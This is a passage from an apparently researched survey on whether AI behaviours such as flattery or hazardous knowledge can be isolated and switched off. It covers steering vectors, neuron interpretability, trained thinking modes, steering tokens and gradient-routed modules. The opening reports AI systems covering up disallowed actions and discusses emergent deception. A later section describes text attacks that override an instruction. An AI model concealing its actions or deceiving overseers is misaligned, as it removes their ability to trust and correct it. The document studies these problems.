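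Some real incidents resemble what Soares feared. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions. From that alone, we can't tell whether general skills combined in an unforeseen way or the training failed to discourage a familiar behaviour. A better test would suppress a model's deception direction, give the model long tasks in which deception would help, and check whether deception returns through a different mechanism. Soares does not think the problem is insoluble. Developers could build an AI whose goals deception would not serve, or make sure that it never combines its skills in this way, though he thinks the second option requires a much deeper understanding of the AI's thinking than most people assume.

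### Emergent misalignment

If behaviours were separate, training a model to do one bad thing would leave its other behaviour alone. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated tasks as well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data. The experimenters then tried to repair the damage with an honesty vector taken from the original model, which they applied in two ways:

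| Model | Misaligned answers (%) | Honesty score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 56.3 |
| After training on risky financial data | 40.7 | 46.2 |
| Steered towards honesty, first method | 24.2 | 79.4 |
| Steered towards honesty, second method | 20.8 | 74.6 |

The honesty direction still worked after the training, which is some evidence that honesty has its own representation in the network. But the same figures show that honesty and the model's other behaviour affected each other. Training on financial examples made the model less honest, and steering only along the honesty direction removed up to half of the misaligned answers. That side effect is welcome here, but a developer who wanted to change honesty alone could not have done so with this direction.

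According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), emergent misalignment appears across model families and sizes, even when training changes only a single rank-1 adapter. An adapter is a small set of added weights, and a rank-1 adapter, like a ROME edit, can add only multiples of one vector to a layer's output. So a small change in one place can shift many traits at once.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to teach models the narrow task without causing the broad damage. They varied the learning schedule for one such task but found no strong case in which the model learned it equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. A narrower solution may still exist, but ordinary training did not easily produce one. The damage was also uneven, and a model's activations on a test question before the narrow training predicted how badly it would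 answer afterwards. The training shifted activations on test questions in much the same directions as on the training examples, and the directions matched more closely where the two sets already occupied similar parts of the activation space. The spread of the damage therefore seems to depend partly on what the model's representations of the tasks already had in common.

It is less certain how many traits change and by how much. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment changed substantially when different judges scored the same outputs. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The benchmark therefore scores eight misaligned behaviours separately and pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of the narrow training spread.

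### Reading a hazard without correcting the answer

A behaviour can also resist control even when the relevant information is easy to find in the network's activations. Basu and colleagues gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to Qwen 2.5 7B. Physicians had judged 144 of them hazardous, and the model flagged 65 of those (45%). A linear classifier reading the model's activations did far better, scoring a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time (an AUROC of 0.982).

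They then tried to use this internal information to correct the model's answers. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model built with 33,732 labelled medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. These are the results for hazardous cases:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Turning hazard concepts off (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Turning random concepts off (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
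| Clamping 20 sparse-autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching activations, α = 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering vector, α = 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In Steerling, the hazard concepts did no better than random ones, and the best setting turned them off rather than on, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. The steering vector did best, but it left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. A random vector at half the steering vector's strength lost more detections than it gained. The comparison leaves out false alarms on harmless cases, which steering the model towards flagging hazards could increase.

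The gap between what the model represents and what it reports is probably smaller than the 53 percentage points given by Basu and colleagues. They subtracted the model's 45% from the classifier's 98.2%, but only the 45% depends on how readily the model raises an alarm. The 45% also came from a program that searched the model's answers for keywords and missed many suitable warnings. A better version of the program raised it to 73%. The data may also have made the classifier's task easier. Physicians had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for research, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that could only tell physician-written cases from real messages would have an AUROC of 0.83.

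The result for sparse features is also weak evidence. Basu and colleagues trained their own autoencoder on the 400 cases, and it used an average of 1,455 features per token, compared with fewer than 300 for the autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They suspect that later layers compensated for the change, but a poor autoencoder could also explain why the change had no effect.

Even so, the study supports a modest version of the sceptics' claim. A classifier can detect a hazard from any trace of it in the activations, but the model's answer depends on which traces the later layers use. A warning may require recognising the danger, judging it urgent and deciding to mention it, and one direction need not control all three. Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model unchanged and using the classifier to alert a human reviewer.

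### The neuron findings of 2026

Sceptics also long argued that a network's behaviours are unlikely to be separable if even its smallest parts, the neurons that detect patterns in feed-forward blocks, mix unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as responding to unrelated things, and gave the example of one in the vision model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

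Evidence from 2026 has weakened this argument considerably. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) showed that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse-autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to establish the older view, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained, though Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

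Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of a single idea. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata also blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 on its architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

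*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas on a newer Qwen model, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that clearly dominated, but some did have several.

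*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. It found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

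Nanda disputes the broader conclusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies that interpretability was supposed to help anticipate new and unexpected behaviour, so researchers' choice of prompts matters a great deal.

In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent tidiness came from how the model routes tokens to experts before the neurons process them, though inneratom-ai did not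 check this in the model that Goodfire tested.

### Clean neurons in shared use

Shone and Dunlap give an example of a neuron with a clear meaning that would still make a poor switch. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron promotes the word "John" both in answers about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in answers about the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who turned it off to make the model forget about password crackers would also interfere with its answers about the Gospel's author.

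Flattery could likewise be a particular combination of neurons, with no neuron of its own. One neuron might detect that the user has stated an opinion, another might detect that the user sounds confident, and a third might promote agreement. Each would have a single function, but the model would also need the first two to correct a mistake tactfully and the third to agree with users who are right.

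Directions still overlap even when individual neurons are clean. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each. All 458,752 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their outputs cannot all be at right angles to each other.

Readable neurons are still useful because they let a developer see in advance what else a change might affect, but so far they have not produced clearly better switches. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap steer models with the output vectors of single neurons and find that this works about as well as trained methods. They also find that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in earlier training. This reuse could help explain emergent misalignment, since a narrow task that strengthens a shared neuron also affects everything else that depends on that neuron.

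### Getting modules to form without labels

Developers could change the training so that a network divides itself into modules. Some methods use labelled data to decide what each module should learn. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, instead let the modules of small image classifiers compete. They divide a layer's neurons into 4, 8 or 16 groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest activations stays on, and the others output zero. The strengths also give a set of routing probabilities, one per group, and training adds this term to the ordinary loss:

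routing loss = average entropy of each image's probabilities − entropy of the average probabilities

Entropy is high when probabilities are spread evenly and low when one dominates. The first part rewards a confident choice for each image, and the second rewards using all the groups. With two groups, the possibilities look like this:

| Routing probabilities | Average entropy | Entropy of average | Loss |
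|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) for every image | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) for every image | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) for half, (0.1, 0.9) for the rest | 0.33 | 0.69 | −0.37 |

Only the last arrangement lowers the loss, although the term doesn't specify which images should go where. On photographs from 100 classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance, and some modules responded mainly to dogs or to vehicles. An older method, which encourages weights to stay within fixed groups, reduced accuracy without giving the groups distinct roles, so weak coupling between weights is evidently not enough to make modules meaningful.

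Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with all the modules on throughout. These modules specialised too, but they came to rely on one another and did not work well alone. A module that looks specialised for dogs may therefore still do something the rest of the network depends on.

Nobody chooses what the modules specialise in, which limits their use as switches. In these experiments, competition sorted photographs by what they showed. In a language model, it might sort text by topic or language. Flattery occurs across topics and languages, so it could then end up in every module.

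## The case that instructions and trained modes are the practical switches

A developer can switch flattery on or off without locating it in the network, even if it involves the whole network. She trains the network to write differently depending on a marker in its input, and training adjusts whichever weights are needed. The marker can be a special token, a mode setting or an ordinary sentence such as "Do not flatter me". Supporters of this approach point out that training includes many examples of responding to such markers, but usually none of responding to a steering vector.

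### How a mark becomes a switch

Suppose the training text contains flattering and candid replies to mistaken users. The flattering ones begin with "Yes" 90% of the time and the candid ones 10% of the time. An ordinary model has to infer from the context which kind of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this kind of prediction as a weighted average:

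p(next token | context) = sum over f of p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

where f is the kind of text. If the context makes flattery 75% likely, "Yes" has a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Now suppose the developer puts a label, "flattering" or "candid", in front of every reply. A model that uses the label can predict "Yes" with probability 0.9 after one label and 0.1 after the other. This lowers the best achievable loss on that token from 0.88 bits to 0.47. The label therefore adds 0.41 bits of information to the context, and this reduction in loss is what trains the model to use it. A label that only repeats what the context makes obvious adds no information, so the model can ignore it. Castillo and colleagues therefore cut up and spliced their training documents to make the text harder to predict from its context.

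The switch can't separate behaviours more cleanly than the training examples do. One in ten of the candid examples still begins with "Yes", and a model that has learned perfectly will reproduce that proportion.

### From control codes to system prompts

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters this way. Their marks, called control codes, mostly recorded where a text came from, such as Wikipedia, product reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Given the opening "A knife" and the code for horror, the model wrote about a scream and a spider. With the code for reviews, it wrote that the knife did its job well and rated it 4.0. Some codes also worked in combinations absent from the training data, though the evidence is a few sample texts, not a success rate.

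Marks can also record quality. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score each sentence of the training text for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it. Text that their small model wrote after the "good" token had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary training. Marking sentences worked much better than marking whole documents, and introducing the marks only in later fine-tuning worked less well. The model had still learned from the toxic sentences, so the "bad" token would presumably make it produce toxic text.

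Instruction training extends the method from a fixed list of marks to ordinary language. Developers fine-tune a model on many instructions paired with suitable answers, until it also follows instructions not in the training data. A developer can then set a behaviour for all its users, without changing the weights, by placing an instruction called a system prompt before each conversation.

### Learned steering tokens

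Two written instructions with the same meaning can have different effects on a model. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, replace the instruction with a steering token, a learned vector that enters the model as if it were a word. During training, one copy of the model receives a question with an instruction such as "Answer in Spanish", and another receives the question with the token. Training adjusts only the token's vector, not the model's weights, to minimise the divergence between the two copies' output probabilities. It uses ten paraphrases of the instruction so that the token doesn't depend on one wording.

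They then trained one more token, meaning roughly "and", on pairs of behaviours. The 15 behaviours were all things a program can check: language, length, capitalisation and number of sentences. These are the percentages of answers from Qwen3-8B that satisfied every request, for combinations that included at least one behaviour the "and" token had not been trained on:

| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
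|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Merged LoRA weights | 44.8 | 17.6 |
| Written instructions | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| Steering tokens | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| Tokens and instructions together | 76.3 | 62.9 |

Both kinds of input mark combined far better than the changes to activations or weights did, but about 40% of the answers still failed at least one of three requests. Rearranging three steering tokens could also change the success rate by more than 20 points on average, a problem that software flags do not have. The advantage over written instructions disappeared on some other models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama. It is easier to check whether an answer is in Spanish than whether it flatters, so these results are weak evidence of how well flattery would combine with other settings.

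### Thinking modes and their leaks

Thinking modes are probably the closest thing current models have to a configuration flag. A hybrid reasoning model has two modes that use the same weights. In thinking mode it writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and in non-thinking mode it answers directly, which is faster and cheaper.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how developers trained the switch into one family of models. They first taught the models to reason, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking answers, with a written flag to indicate which was wanted. The non-thinking examples also contained an empty thinking block, so a developer can force non-thinking mode by inserting an empty block at the start of the answer, as if the model had already finished thinking. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that, in early experiments, written flags switched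 modes more reliably than the empty block. According to *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), newer open models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemma 4, still have such a setting.

In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the two modes are really separate. They gave Qwen3-8B mathematics and science questions in both modes and counted words such as "wait" and "hmm", which tend to accompany reasoning. For comparison, they ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, and it used none of these words.

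| Test | Reflection words, thinking | Reflection words, non-thinking | Average tokens, non-thinking | Average tokens, older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 83,703 | 646 | 958 | 703 |
| AIME24 | 12,184 | 184 | 4,062 | 1,729 |
| GPQA | 66,152 | 616 | 1,365 | 775 |

By this count, the switch removes about 99% of the reflection. However, a language model acting as judge found reasoning in 92–100% of the non-thinking answers from three Qwen3 models. That result makes the switch look less effective than it is, because the judge counted any step-by-step working in the visible answer, and the prompt in the example that Wang and colleagues print asks for such working.

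The two models in the table also had different training, so leakage may not explain the longer answers. A better-controlled experiment trained three models from the same starting point on 80,000 examples each, one with only thinking answers, one with only non-thinking answers, and one with a mixture. On MATH500, the mixed model's non-thinking answers averaged 2,971 tokens and contained 64,622 reflection words, while those of the model trained only on non-thinking answers averaged 430 tokens and contained none. On AIME24, a harder test, the mixed model used only one such word. Leakage therefore depends heavily on the input, which makes it a failure of reach as well as completeness.

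Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by using more data, taking the two kinds of answers from different questions, raising the share of non-thinking answers and teaching reasoning first. Compared with standard training, this cut the number of reflection words on MATH500 from 5,917 to 522 and roughly halved the length of the answers, with no loss of accuracy in either mode.

Some of the same researchers later blamed the remaining leakage on the shared weights. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each layer two feed-forward blocks, one per mode, and used the flag to select between them. On AIME24, the average number of reflection words in a Qwen3-4B model's non-thinking answers fell from 6.01 to 0.35, and accuracy rose from 35% to 45%. The modes still shared their attention blocks, which may be why some leakage remained.

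*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that turning thinking on or off also changes which of a user's other instructions the model follows, such as requirements about the form of the answer.

### Further training can reopen a closed mode

Developers often improve the non-thinking mode with reinforcement learning. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen3 models answer mathematics problems in this mode and reinforced whatever produced correct answers. They found that much of the improvement came from the thinking mode. In the 8-billion-parameter model, non-thinking accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Before this training, the model scored 74% in thinking mode. Its non-thinking answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the number of reflection words per answer rose from 1.3 to 13.

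To see whether the activations had moved as well, they took the difference v between the model's average activations in the two modes on the same text. If δ is the change that training made to the non-thinking activations, then

α = (δ · v) / |v|²

is 0 if the activations have not moved towards thinking mode and 1 if they have moved the full distance. The trained model reached 0.56. Zhu and colleagues then replaced eight dimensions of its activations, the ones that best separated the two modes, with the original model's values. This removed 75% of the gain in accuracy, while replacing eight other high-variance dimensions removed 22%.

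They also found that a few heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, detect the switch, while the rest of the network acts on it. About 90% of the heads give the empty thinking block less than 1% of their attention. When the researchers blocked attention to it in the 5% of heads that attend to it most, the original model's activations moved 78% of the way to thinking mode, compared with 3% when they did the same to a random 5%.

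Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, extended the test to three models and three training methods. They measured how far each trained model had drifted towards thinking mode and steered it back by the same distance. The nine trained versions that had both improved and drifted towards thinking lost between 42% and 79% of their gains. Steering can also damage a model, and repetition did increase, but steering in a random direction had almost no effect on accuracy. Two versions that had drifted the other way and become less accurate improved when the researchers reversed their drift.

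The switch failed to persist in these experiments even though nobody was trying to defeat it. Training rewarded correct answers, and thinking produces more of them, so the setting stopped controlling the behaviour. The results also bring this position closer to the view that behaviours are directions. Steering the original models towards thinking mode, with no further training, reproduced 92–110% of the best trained version's gain. Training a mode can evidently create a direction that someone else can use to override it.

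### SteerScope: prompting against activation steering

AxBench found that a written instruction beat several ways of changing activations, but it checked only a few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader test called SteerScope. It compares 23 methods on the instruction-trained Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts from the same source as AxBench.

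The methods belong to four families:

- Vectors and other interventions computed directly from activations, such as the difference between two averages or a sparse-autoencoder feature.
- Interventions that training has optimised for the concept.
- Interventions that a second network generates from a description of the concept.
- Methods that do not act directly on activations: two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning.

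In Prompt Steering, the main prompting method, a language model writes a short instruction for each concept, and the program puts it before the user's question. A simpler version uses one fixed sentence for all concepts.

SteerScope has 15 measures. One is efficacy, which a language model grades from 0 to 2 by how clearly the answer expresses the concept. Eleven cover side effects on relevance to the question, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, strict instruction following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and refusal of harmless requests. The last three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the amount and choice of training data.

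The overall side effect is an average of the eleven losses, each divided by the range of its scale:

side effect = (1/11) × sum of (score without steering − score with steering) / range

with the sign reversed where a lower score is better. If fluency falls from 2.0 to 1.6 on its two-point scale, accuracy in mathematics falls from 60% to 55% and nothing else changes, the result is (0.2 + 0.05)/11, or about 0.02.

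On both models, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than Prompt Steering without a larger overall side effect. The strongest competitor was A-PSR, which learns a direction and a gate at every layer to imitate a prompt's effect. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Side effects generally grew with steering strength, although weak steering sometimes improved other abilities slightly. Methods that trained an intervention mostly did better than those that computed one directly.

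Results for the smaller model on 50 concepts in English show the tradeoff. All three columns use two-point scales, and each method runs at the strength that best balanced its three scores.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
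| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Prompt Steering doesn't have the strongest effect, so a developer who needs more of the concept and can tolerate less relevant answers might choose A-PSR. Wording also matters a great deal. The fixed sentence had a weaker effect than the tailored instructions and reduced relevance almost three times as much.

The average weights all eleven side effects equally, which few developers would do. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat Prompt Steering on both efficacy and side effects. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, the figure was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger, so someone who cares about only one or two side effects could still find a better method.

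Other limits are harder to remove by reweighting. Both models are small and date from 2024. All the single-layer methods used layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger. Another layer might suit some of them better. The comparison tested prompting at one strength but most activation methods at 14. As in AxBench, the task was to add a topic to an answer, not to remove a behaviour.

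### Text that outvotes the instruction

An instruction is part of the text the model reads, so other text can counteract it. In the earlier example, suppose a request for candour makes a candid reply 19 times as likely as a flattering one. The probability of "Yes" falls to 0.14. If a long, fawning exchange follows, of a kind 57 times as common in flattering conversations as in candid ones, the odds become three to one in favour of flattery, and the probability of "Yes" returns to 0.7. Real models don't weigh evidence this neatly, but Castillo and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why text can override a mark.

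In one test, a language model proposed up to eight endings for the user's message, designed to remove a concept that an instruction had requested. In two open models with 3 billion parameters, the instruction kept only 26% and 19% of its original effect.

Their remedy is to feed the mark in through a separate encoder. They built a 3-billion-parameter model with such an encoder for 844 marks, built from sparse-autoencoder features. The part of the model that writes text can read from the encoder, but the text cannot alter what the encoder holds. Under the same attack, this model kept 88–92% of the effect. In a controlled comparison of smaller models with the same data and training recipe, concept scores after various attacks were 1.25 to 1.50 with the separate encoder and at most 0.83 without it. An attacker who can write directly into the model's activations still weakens the switch. The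 3-billion-parameter model is also much less capable than the best of its size, scoring 35% on the MMLU knowledge test compared with 57% for Qwen2.5-3B, which had far more training.

Long conversations can have a similar effect without an attacker, as when models drifted away from the Assistant persona in therapy-like chats. Repeating the mark should help. *Nemotron-Cascade* allows a flag on every user message, and the model with the separate channel receives its marks again with each segment of text. But a mark that works on short passages may still weaken over a long chat. Korbak and colleagues, for example, measured toxicity in samples of at most 128 tokens.

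### Hidden capabilities, coarse settings and trained baselines

Instructions also leave the capability in place. Zhu and colleagues point out that non-thinking mode hides the ability to reason at length without removing it. That is a serious drawback for knowledge of virology, but closer to an advantage for flattery or brevity, since a developer who turns off a behaviour may later want it back.

A flag needs only two positions, so it doesn't require the fine control that the multiplier α provides. Critics object that instructions lack this control, since a request like "Flatter me slightly less" is vague and can't be set to 0.7. Training can provide intermediate settings where they are useful, however. Qwen3 can answer from an incomplete chain of reasoning, so a developer can cut off its thinking at a set budget. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, this ability emerged from training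 on the two modes, without any examples of answering from incomplete reasoning. Liu and Honavar note that OpenAI and Anthropic offer several levels of reasoning effort.

The comparison in SteerScope may also seem unfair, because developers had already trained both Gemma models extensively to follow instructions but not to respond to steering vectors. Castillo and colleagues have evidence that this training matters. After they fine-tuned Pythia, an older model with 2.8 billion parameters, on ordinary conversations, prompts barely steered it. They then trained it further on conversations whose prompts requested a concept. After that, prompting had a stronger effect than any other method they tested, including their separate channel, and it kept 85% of that effect under the attack with proposed endings.

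The objection is therefore right about the baseline, but it also supports the case for trained switches, since prompting works well because developers have trained models to follow instructions. SteerScope is a fair guide for choosing a method for a model that already follows instructions. It is much weaker evidence about whether behaviours have directions inside the network, since a direction could exist and still be harder to use than a prompt.

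## The case that separable parts must be built in during training

Some researchers want to shape a network's internal parts as deliberately as developers now teach models to follow instructions. In their view, a developer can make a behaviour cleanly switchable by deciding, before or during training, which weights will store it.

The simplest approach is to train several models. Suppose a developer wants one model that knows virology, for vetted laboratories, and one that doesn't, for everybody else. She can train the second model from scratch on data with the virology papers removed, which is called data filtering. The second model has no virology knowledge for a prompt to bring out, but every combination of settings needs its own training run, which is far too expensive for the largest models. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get the same result from a single run.

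### Gradient routing

In the forward pass of each training step, the network predicts the next token and the training program measures the loss. In the backward pass, the program works back through the layers and computes a gradient for every weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, so any example can normally change any weight.

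Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the developer choose which examples change which weights. Their method replaces a layer's activation a with

a′ = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where m is a mask of ones and zeros that depends on the example. The stop function returns a unchanged but blocks gradients from passing through it. Whatever the mask, a′ equals a, so the prediction stays the same. But the example can only teach the parts of the network where m is 1.

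In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the gradients for the token "California" to the first dimension of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, adding one number to that dimension made the model write about California. The dimension had also become associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed those words. They had chosen the location of a steering direction in advance instead of searching for it.

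One way to remove knowledge is to add spare neurons to a network, route the unwanted text to those neurons during training, and then delete them. In a small model trained on children's stories, this removed much of the model's ability to predict stories about forests and trees.

### Masking activations or masking weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found that it matters a great deal where the mask goes. Take a single neuron in the general part of the network, which should learn nothing from virology texts. Leaving out the nonlinearity, it computes h = w₁x from its input x and writes y = w₂h to the residual stream. Let x = 2, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, and suppose that the gradient of the loss at y is 1. The chain rule then gives these gradients:

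| Method | For w₁ | For w₂ | Passed back to earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Mask the gradient at the activation h | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mask the gradients of the weights | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Masking at the activation, as Cloud and colleagues did, causes two problems. The output weight w₂ is still updated on the virology text, because its gradient does not pass through the mask. Earlier layers also lose the gradient that would have reached them through this neuron, which distorts what they learn. Shilov and colleagues instead compute all the gradients normally, then zero those for the protected weights just before the update. They call this selective gradient masking and apply it to neurons and attention heads in every layer.

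They also change the forward pass by setting the removable weights to zero when a text is confidently labelled as general, so the rest of the network has to work without them. This step seems important. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an experiment that routed repeated texts to one group of neurons and all other texts to another. Even with all its neurons in place, the model performed worse than an ordinary one, and deleting the first group did more damage the longer the model was trained. The rest of the network had probably come to depend on that group because it was always present.

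Shilov and colleagues tested their method by removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with two filters, one that dropped biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to do equally well:

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | Other topics |
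|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and its neighbours | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A high figure is desirable for biology, the topic to be removed, but undesirable for every other topic. The filters have negative figures for other topics because the computation saved by filtering was used to train on more articles about those topics. Masking removed the most biology and harmed the neighbouring sciences less than the strict filter did, but it slightly slowed the learning of everything else.

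The removal was also hard to undo. The model needed 350 steps of further training on biology to catch up with an ordinary one, the same number as the strictly filtered model. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles activations on the topic after training, needed only 50.

The switch also worked poorly in its "on" position. Even before the researchers deleted the removable weights, an ordinary model could have matched the model's performance in biology with 85% less computation. A larger removable part and looser masking reduced that figure to 30%, but also made the removal less complete. After deletion, an ordinary model could have matched the new version with 88% less computation, compared with 99% for the original.

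### GRAM's core and modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed their method for use in both positions. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Every layer keeps its large feed-forward block, the core, and gains a small extra block for each domain that the developer may want to turn off. The output of the feed-forward part is

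h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the core, the other Es are the modules, and each m is 0 or 1. The core always runs, so m₁ = 1. If the core outputs (2, 1) and the virology module outputs (0, 3), the layer adds (2, 4) to the residual stream with virology on and (2, 1) with it off. An inactive module contributes exactly nothing, as in the branch of a program that does not run.

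This is only useful if virology has collected in its own module, which depends on how the developer trains the network. In the main experiment, these rules applied to each batch of text:

| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core and, 20% of the time, one random module | Every part that runs |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The module always, the core half the time |

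Here the core includes the attention blocks and everything else the domains share. The two percentages are compromises. In tests on children's stories, letting the core learn from every specialised batch improved the model on both general and specialised stories, but more specialised knowledge remained when the modules were off. Running some general text with random modules trains the core to work whether or not a module is present. If general text never ran with a module, turning one on hurt performance on general stories. If it always did, the core came to depend on the modules and performed badly without them.

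### Reading a compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure everything against an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. They record how its loss on each domain falls during training and fit a curve. The compute ratio of another model is then

compute ratio = (training steps at which the ordinary model reached the other model's loss) / (total training steps of the ordinary model)

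In the experiment on children's stories, one module was dedicated to stories about deadlines. With that module off and a different one on, the model did as well on deadline stories as the ordinary model had after 61% of its training.

The fair comparison for the "off" score is with filtering, not with zero. A model that had never seen a deadline story still scored 0.65, because most of what helps to predict such a story is ordinary English. Small differences in loss can also produce large differences in the ratio. If loss is proportional to steps to the power of −0.1, a loss 5% above the ordinary model's final value gives a ratio of 1.05⁻¹⁰, or about 0.61.

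These are the average ratios from the same experiment, which had four removable topics and a model of 26 million parameters:

| Method | General stories | Topics on | Topics off | Topics off, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, one model per setting | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

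The last column shows how much each model recovered after the researchers briefly trained it on the removed topics. GRAM recovered about as much as the filtered models, while the unlearned model returned almost to normal. The adapters look best in the last two columns, but the model with adapters was also clearly worse at general stories, which probably explains some of the difference.

GRAM was asked to continue a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his house. With the alien module on, it wrote about a glowing alien. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots in the fields rather than refusing or producing nonsense.

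### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

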